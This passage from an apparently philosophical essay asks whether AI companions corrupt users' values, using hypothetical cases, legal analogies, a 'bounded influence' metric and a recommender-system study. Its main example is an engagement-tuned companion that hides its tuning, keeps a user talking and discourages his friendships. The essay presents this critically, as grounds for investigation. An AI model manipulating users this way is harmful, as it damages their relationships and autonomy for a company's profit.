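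The final values are the same in both cases, as with Ammann's two jazz lovers, so they can't explain the difference. On the eight questions, we would flag the first companion for concealing how the company had tuned it, profiting from the extra hours, turning him against other people and delaying his exit. He has also lost friendships that he valued before and still values. The second company earns a subscription fee, as a therapist does for sessions, and nothing else in its conduct needs explaining.

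*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues against treating use as proof of benefit. If a system can alter what people want, their use of it doesn't independently show that they are better off. By that reasoning, the first company couldn't rely on Owen's three hours a night with its product to show that it was good for him. The paper also argues that the more a system can shape preferences, the more its makers should have to disclose, and the easier it should be for users to challenge or reverse its influence. It calls for separate measures of well-being as well. In Owen's case, the simplest would be to ask about his friends.

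We can vary Owen's story to see which part matters most. If the company still tunes the companion to increase the time he spends with it, but the companion never discourages his friendships, the case is much like a social media feed, and people disagree about whether those corrupt values. If a charity runs a clingy companion that accidentally turns him against his friends, he loses the same friends even though nobody profits. The discouragement therefore seems to matter more than the motive behind it.

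Even in the first version, the flag doesn't show that Owen's love of drawing is corrupt. That love may be as much his own as it is in the second version. We can be fairly confident that the companion damaged his friendships, and that his approval of his new priorities is weaker evidence because he had nobody to argue with. If he still preferred drawing to promotion a year after leaving the app, the remaining complaint would be about the friends he lost.

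### Does the agreement depend on force?

A defender of the AI companies could object that people agree values were corrupted only in the prison case, where the captors used force. The tobacco companies and the convent used no force, but what people agree about in those cases is a craving and a gift of railway stock, not corrupted values. On this argument, we can't infer anything from the older cases about a chatbot that a person willingly uses.

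The objection is a good one, and the other two cases only partly answer it. Engineered addiction shows that people will condemn a gradual influence on willing customers. Such addiction can change values as well as cravings, as when a gambler comes to care less about her children. Miss Allcard's case shows that an intelligent adult can understand a decision and make it willingly, yet still have grounds to challenge it because of the relationship in which she made it. Together these cases show that an influence can be open to criticism even when it involves no force.

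The defender is right about a narrower claim, that no agreed case involves an adult whose values changed without force, who lost nothing by her own standards, and who stayed content after the influence had ended. The agreed cases therefore can't settle whether an AI case of this kind counts as corruption.

The comparison leaves open whether a case it doesn't cover is corruption. Similarly, a trial that tested a medicine only on adults doesn't show whether it is safe for children. To clear an AI system, we would need to show that its influence resembles the innocent cases in some way. Sharma and colleagues list several possibilities in the instructions for their rating model. The AI may have helped a user put into words values she already had but hadn't fully examined, or she may have held a view because of a factual mistake and changed it once she learned the facts. If Ruth had felt for years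 that the Sundays were an empty ritual, the assistant may have only helped her say so. If she had found out that her father would rather spend Sundays at his bowls club, she could stop going without valuing him any less. Either fact would largely clear the assistant.

Keeping a reason to investigate separate from a verdict is equally important. Lindley expected the recipient of an unusually large gift to explain it, and some recipients can. If an AI companion discourages friendships, someone should likewise examine what the company trained it to do, read samples of its conversations and talk to former users. Investigators might find that the discouraging replies were rare, or that the company had already removed them. Weaker evidence can justify an inquiry because an unnecessary inquiry does far less damage than an unjust ban.

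### Measuring how far someone has moved

An investigator can't examine every user's life, so it would help to have a measurement that shows where to look. Kanwal and Tran propose one under the name "bounded influence". They compare how a person's preferences develop under an AI system with how they would have developed under some baseline. In their notation, θ<sub>t</sub> is the person's preferences at time *t*, π is the system's way of behaving (its policy), and π<sub>0</sub> is the baseline policy. The gap between the two at time *t* is

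Δ(*t*) = *d*(E<sub>π</sub>[θ<sub>t</sub>], E<sub>π<sub>0</sub></sub>[θ<sub>t</sub>]),

where E stands for the expected, or average, result under each policy and *d* is a measure of distance. They then set two limits:

Δ(*t*) ≤ δ<sub>max</sub> at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*.

The first limits the gap at any one time, and the second limits the sum of the gaps up to the final time *T*, so *B* caps the total influence.

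Ruth falls 3 points a month. If she would have stayed at 80 without the assistant, and δ<sub>max</sub> is set at 10, she would pass the first limit in the fourth month. The twelve monthly gaps grow from 3 points to 36 and add up to 234, which we would compare with *B*.

Kanwal and Tran describe the first limit as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula measures how far Ruth is from the baseline, not how far she has moved since last month. This is more useful, because she would never have exceeded a true speed limit of 10 points a month. Their second limit gives more weight to changes that last. A shift of 20 points that disappears after a month adds 20 to the total, while a shift of 5 points that lasts a year adds 60.

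However, averages can hide large changes. If an assistant raised half its users' sense of duty by 20 points and lowered the other half's by 20, the average would not change and the measured gap would be zero. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot exploited only the 2 per cent of users who were vulnerable. If a real product moved 2 per cent of its users by 40 points and left the rest alone, the average would move by less than one point. Investigators would also have to look at individuals and small groups.

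They would also have to decide what to measure. Callard, following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, says that valuing something means believing it is good, having feelings about it, seeing it as giving reasons to act, and regarding all these responses as justified. A rating out of 100 might capture only Ruth's belief. She could rate family duty at 44 and still cry when her father rings. Researchers would do better to also ask about her feelings and record how she spends her Sundays.

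### The choice of baseline

Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open. They suggest that it could be minimal intervention in some settings, while an AI tutor might be compared with a human one. They admit that a baseline without intervention fails when a person's existing path is harmful, as in addiction. If an app helped a smoker lose his desire to smoke, the formula would flag the app because the result is far from the baseline, in which he keeps smoking.

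Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried two baselines for preference shifts in a simulation. The first was the user's initial preferences, which they call a very crude choice because people's tastes change anyway and nobody wants a system that tries to keep them fixed. The second was how the user's tastes would develop under random recommendations, which they use as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They trained one system to maximise long-term engagement and another to do so while keeping the user's preferences close to both baselines.

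The system trained only for engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, but −0.08 when the researchers judged the same recommendations by the simulated users' initial preferences. The system that stayed close to the baselines scored 5.28 on engagement and 6.21 by initial preferences. It got about 30 per cent less engagement, but its recommendations would still have pleased the users as they were at the start. The researchers deliberately built the simulation so that a system would gain from changing people's tastes, so the results don't show how often real recommenders do this. The researchers treat a large departure from the baselines as a reason to investigate further, and concede that their method will penalise some harmless changes.

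A random recommender might show Finley some gardening videos along with the jazz, but it is unclear what a random assistant would tell Ruth about her father. She has at least three plausible baselines, which give different answers. If she had never used an assistant, she might have tired of the Sundays anyway and ended the year at 70, a final gap of 26 points. If she had used an assistant that only drafted letters, she might have ended at 75, a gap of 31. If a wise aunt had advised her, she might have ended at 50, a gap of 6. With a limit of 10 points, her year fails against the first two baselines and might pass against the third. These figures are invented, but researchers could estimate the first two baselines by randomly assigning people to use a full assistant, a letter-writing tool or nothing. They would have to decide what good advice about a father is before using the aunt as a baseline,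 and that is close to what Ruth and her sister disagree about.

Owen's values follow the same path with both companions, so Δ(*t*) is the same every month whichever baseline we use. The formula measures how far his values have moved, but the companions differ in how they moved them. To detect that difference, investigators would also have to measure the companions' conduct, including how often they discourage him from seeing people and how long they keep him talking after he says goodnight, and count how many Thursdays he still plays football.
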